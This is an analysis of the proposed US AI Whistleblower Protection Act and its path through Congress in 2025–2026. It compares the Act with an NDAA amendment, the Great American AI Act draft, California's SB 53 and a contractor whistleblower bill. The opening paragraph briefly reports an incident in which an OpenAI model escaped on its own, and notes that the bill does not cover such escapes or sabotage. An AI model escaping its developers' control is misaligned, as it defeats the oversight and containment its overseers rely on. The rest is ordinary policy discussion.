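The bill's definition of a security vulnerability covers only lapses that could let someone acquire AI technology they should not have. It does not cover sabotage or a model that escapes on its own. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, nobody acquired the OpenAI model that escaped, so an employee who had foreseen the escape would have had to rely on the danger standard. The threshold for theft is low, however, because the lapse need only be one that "could potentially allow" it, and the worker does not have to show that the theft would harm the public.

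### Agreements that discourage reports

No contract can waive the rights the Act creates, and no agreement can force a worker into arbitration or mediation before she seeks relief. Bullock and Arnold welcome this because the threat of a lawsuit over a nondisclosure agreement can deter someone from reporting, even if the company would lose.

Sayidali and colleagues object that the clause helps only people who have already spoken. Under the Act, a company could still ask staff to sign sweeping agreements that it cannot enforce against a whistleblower. They cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, said that such agreements deter whistleblowing because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

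Securities law addresses silencing agreements through Rule 21F-17, which lets the SEC punish a company for imposing one whether or not it silenced anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues have drafted a similar ban for the Act. For it to work the same way, an agency would have to look for such agreements, as the SEC does, because employees who believe they must stay silent are unlikely to report them.

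Employees on work visas have another reason to stay silent, because losing their job can mean losing their right to live in the United States. The Act does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaint is pending.

### Outside testers

The Act covers only people paid by an employer, but AI companies rely on outsiders to test their models. Sayidali and colleagues point out that unpaid academics and invited testers would have no protection if a company cut off their access after an inconvenient finding. They accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off.

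The Act would protect researchers employed by independent evaluation organisations against their own employer, but not against the AI company whose model they test. Their reports to that company also would not count as internal reports, because the people receiving them work for a different employer.

Grassley has faced this problem before. Gitau and colleagues recount that he and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, objected when the Labor Department read it narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress responded in 2010 by extending the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that it also covers contractors' employees.

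Adding outside testers to the definition would not be enough, because reinstatement and back pay would do little for someone who never had a salary. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement and letting them go directly to court. The court would still need a suitable remedy, such as an order restoring the tester's access.

### Trade secrets and vagueness

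Bullock and Arnold concede that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors, but they reply that the Act protects reports of danger only if they stay inside the company or go to appropriate officials. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* likewise concludes that the Act safeguards employers' legitimate interests. The word "lawful" also protects companies, since an employee who steals files cannot rely on the Act merely because she later sends them to Congress.

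The objection that the bill is vague is harder to dismiss. It doesn't define "appropriately respond", so a manager may not know which warnings it protects. Bullock and Arnold's general answer is that the bill imposes no safety procedures and only asks companies not to retaliate. A cautious employer can comply by never punishing a good-faith warning. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for the employee, who has to guess before she reports whether her warning will qualify.

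### Proving why a company fired someone

Even with a clear definition, an employer and an employee may disagree about the motive for a dismissal. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, gives both accounts. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had raised child-safety concerns in the weeks before her dismissal. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

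Under the Act, Beiermeister would first have to show that her objections were protected reports, which is uncertain because they concerned a product that had not yet been released. She would then have to show that they contributed to her dismissal, and could cite the timing as evidence. OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Much would depend on its internal records, such as those of when the colleague complained and who decided to dismiss her.

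Gitau and colleagues would make retaliation easier for workers to prove by presuming it whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise. California already has such a rule. The presumption would help workers least when the employer has another documented reason for the punishment, because the dispute would then depend on that reason anyway.

A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI says they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Breaking a company policy is not necessarily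 unlawful, so that accusation alone would not remove the Act's protection. But OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have dismissed anyone who handled information the same way.

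## What happened in Congress, May 2025 to December 2026

The Senate referred the Act to the HELP Committee on 15 May 2025. As of 5 June 2026, Legisletter showed no further action and no debate on the Senate floor. Later that month, Grassley and Coons tried to add the same protections to the annual defence authorization bill.

### A year in committee

A Senate bill normally reaches the floor after a markup, a meeting where committee members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. The chairman decides which bills get one. Cassidy did not advance the Act in the year after his committee received it, although 22 groups had written to him in support.

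The small number of cosponsors does not explain much by itself. The FAMILY Act, a House bill on paid leave, has 201 cosponsors, but Legisletter's tracker of employment bills shows no action after its referral to committee in September 2025. Two House bills by Kevin Kiley of California, with 31 and 23 cosponsors, were on the list of bills ready for a floor vote by February 2026. Republicans control the House, and Kiley introduced his bills as a Republican, while the FAMILY Act's sponsor is a Democrat.

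By that measure, the Act has weak support on the HELP Committee, where it needs support most. In June 2026, Hawley was still the only Republican on the committee who had cosponsored it.

### The defence amendment

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades, so members whose own bills are stuck have reason to attach them to it. The bill sets military policy and authorizes spending, and a separate appropriations bill provides the money. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a spending bill that funds a 3.6 percent military pay raise, which follows the authorization bill.

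The House version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is H.R. 8800 and the Senate version is S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 24 June 2026 Grassley submitted amendment 6115 to the Senate version, with Coons as his only cosponsor. The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), which means that a senator could call it up later, not that it was rejected.

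The amendment was one of 541 that senators submitted that day alone, many of which had little to do with defence. The first on the list, from Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, would have changed part of the Safe Drinking Water Act. Most such amendments never get their own vote. Senate leaders usually package the ones that nobody opposes, so an uncontroversial amendment has a better chance.

Sayidali and colleagues describe amendment 6115 as "nearly identical" to the Act. The original bill already protects contractors as well as employees and provides meaningful remedies, two features for which they credit the amendment. The bill's definition of an employer also includes contractors and subcontractors, so those businesses could not retaliate against their own workers either.

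Sayidali and colleagues find the same main gaps in both versions, including the lack of explicit protection for equity. If Congress adopted the amendment, it would still have to fix those gaps.

The House's draft of the defence bill included a much narrower measure, proposed by an Armed Services subcommittee in May 2026. It would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Department of Defense, with provisions for "protected disclosures", according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), which calls other details of the proposal vague. Because the programme concerns the department's own AI, it would probably do nothing for an engineer worried about a commercial model that the military does not use.

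### The defence bill runs into trouble

The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recounted in *POGO's FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* (September 2026) that the Senate failed to take up its own version. The vote was 50 to 46 in favor, but it takes 60 votes to overcome opposition to starting debate.

The failed vote set back amendment 6115, because senators cannot adopt an amendment to a bill they have not taken up. In August, Sayidali and colleagues had called the defence bill the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

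The amendment could still become law without a separate Senate vote. In 2021 and 2022 the Senate did not pass its own defence bill, and the leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated a text that both chambers then passed. If that happened again, Grassley and Coons would have to persuade those leaders to include the whistleblower language. This route would avoid the HELP Committee's markup, though negotiators often consult the responsible committee before accepting a provision.

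On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, wrote to the four committee leaders about the bill (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The timing suggests that the bill's contents were still undecided then. For the amendment to become law in this Congress, negotiators would have to accept it and both chambers would have to pass the negotiated text by 3 January 2027.

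### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, who leads the House companion bill, has also included whistleblower protections in a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which he drafted with Lori Trahan. The protections are in section 113 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 2 June. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so no committee can vote on it yet. Sayidali and colleagues still described the Act as a draft on 20 August.

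They praise the draft with more reservations than they do the Act. They write that all three proposals broadly follow good practice by protecting workers who reasonably believe what they report, covering reports inside and outside the company, and barring companies from making workers agree to arbitration before a dispute arises. But they include the draft only "to an extent", and they treat the danger standard as the defining feature of Grassley's bill. A worker comparing the two proposals could therefore start with how section 113 treats warnings about dangers that break no law.

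Unlike the Act, the draft would also block some state AI laws for three years. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the block applies to laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and could enforce general laws on matters such as privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

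The draft's block on state AI laws makes it a riskier way to pass whistleblower protections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a cosponsor of the Act, that removed an earlier block from a budget bill. The new block is shorter and comes with federal rules, so some senators who opposed the earlier one might accept it. But whistleblower protections in the draft would still depend on the much larger dispute over state AI laws.

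The draft could, however, make the Act more useful if both became law. According to Tech Policy Press, the draft would require companies to report AI incidents to federal regulators, and each violation could cost them as much as $1 million a day. An employee who knew her company was hiding such an incident could report a breach of federal law without having to show that the danger was substantial and specific.

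Senators have been negotiating their own AI package since September 2026. The package could give the sponsors another way to pass the protections if the negotiators agree to include them.

### California's protections

While Congress considered these proposals, California enacted SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law imposes safety and transparency duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It also forbids those developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, or to use contracts to stop those employees from reporting.

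SB 53 protects far fewer people than the Act would. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, but legislators removed them before passing the bill. The Act would protect employees and independent contractors whatever their job. For example, it would protect a payroll clerk who came across evidence of a dangerous model, while SB 53 probably would not.

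California also sets a much higher threshold for reports of danger than the Act does. The danger must come from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. If an engineer reasonably expected a model's instructions to injure about 20 people operating industrial machinery, her warning would fall below California's threshold but could meet the Act's.

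However, Sayidali and colleagues overstate the limit when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above that threshold. The law separately protects covered employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53. Unlike the Act, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee could report that her company had skipped a promised test, even if the test concerned a smaller danger.

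The Great American AI Act draft would block SB 53, California's frontier safety law. Its effect on SB 53's whistleblower provisions is less certain because they are in the state's Labor Code. An employee could argue that the provisions regulate employment rather than the development of models. A company could answer that they apply only to AI developers and so are not a general law.

California's ordinary whistleblower law would have a better chance of surviving because it applies to employers in every industry. It protects employees who report violations of state or federal law. But if the block suspended SB 53's safety duties, a company that ignored its published framework would no longer be violating SB 53, and employees would have less to report. The Act by itself would add federal protection without suspending any state law.

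### A whistleblower bill that passed the Senate

In spring 2026 the Senate passed a different whistleblower bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored it, and Grassley was the original cosponsor, according to the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025). The bill strengthens existing laws that protect people who work on federal contracts and grants.

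| Step | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Contractor bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 May 2025, S. 1792 | 5 March 2025, S. 874 |
| Committee | HELP | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Committee sent it to the Senate | No action by 5 June 2026 | 9 December 2025 |
| Senate passed it | No action by 5 June 2026 | 29 April 2026, and again as S. 4631 on 21 May 2026 |

The Senate passed the contractor bill by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objected and there was no recorded vote. Peters told senators that the bill would stop federal officials from directing contractors to retaliate and stop employers from using nondisclosure agreements to get around whistleblower law (Congressional Record, 2026). It would also protect workers who refuse an order to break the law in connection with a federal contract or grant.

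Three weeks later the Senate passed almost the same text again as S. 4631, this time at the request of its majority leader, John Thune. Apart from the year in the title, the main difference is that the first text would have replaced paragraph 7 of one part of the defence contracting law, while the second, in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces paragraph 8. The Senate probably passed the bill again to correct a drafting error.

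After passing the Senate, the bill still needed House approval. Peters said in April that the House oversight committee had unanimously approved a companion bill, H.R. 5578. The text of that bill appears in the Congressional Record in the House's floor proceedings.

The contractor bill matters for AI workers because it also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". No senator objected to applying that standard to private companies with federal contracts, which existing law already does. This weakens any argument that the standard is too vague for private employers in general, though applying it to every company that works with AI would still be a large extension.

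The contractor laws may already protect some AI company employees, because several large AI developers have federal contracts. Their clause on danger does not mention the contract, unlike the clauses on waste and mismanagement. Read literally, it could protect an engineer at such a company who tells Congress that a model helps people make nerve agents, even if the government does not use that model. But a court might decide that the danger has to be connected to the contract.

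The Act would still add a good deal to the protection in the contractor laws. Those laws do not help employees of a company without federal contracts or grants, and their danger standard does not mention national security. If the same engineer warned that foreign spies could steal the model, she might struggle to describe this as a danger to public health or safety. Under the Act, she could report it as an AI security vulnerability.

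### Possible reasons for the difference

Neither Cassidy nor his committee appears to have explained publicly why the Act has not advanced, so the reasons can only be inferred. The clearest difference is that the contractor bill had support in the committees responsible for it. Peters is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that approved his bill, and the House companion's sponsors included James Comer, who chairs the House oversight committee. Grassley, by contrast, does not sit on Cassidy's committee, HELP.

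The bills' subjects probably matter too. The contractor bill amends laws that companies already follow, and it protects taxpayers' money. The Act would create a new right to sue in an industry that Congress has barely regulated, and it would cover ordinary businesses that use AI, not only AI developers. BSA The Software Alliance lobbied on the Act, but the filings don't show whether it supported or opposed it, so the lobbying is not evidence that the software industry blocked the Act.

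A third possibility is that members are waiting for a larger AI bill. Obernolte included whistleblower protections in his own draft, which fits this explanation, as does the amendment to the defence bill. But Grassley and Coons may have turned to the defence bill because the committee had not acted, in which case the delay caused the search for a larger bill.

The Senate can also pass a bill without waiting for a committee if no senator objects, as it did with S. 4631. Grassley could ask the Senate to pass the Act this way.
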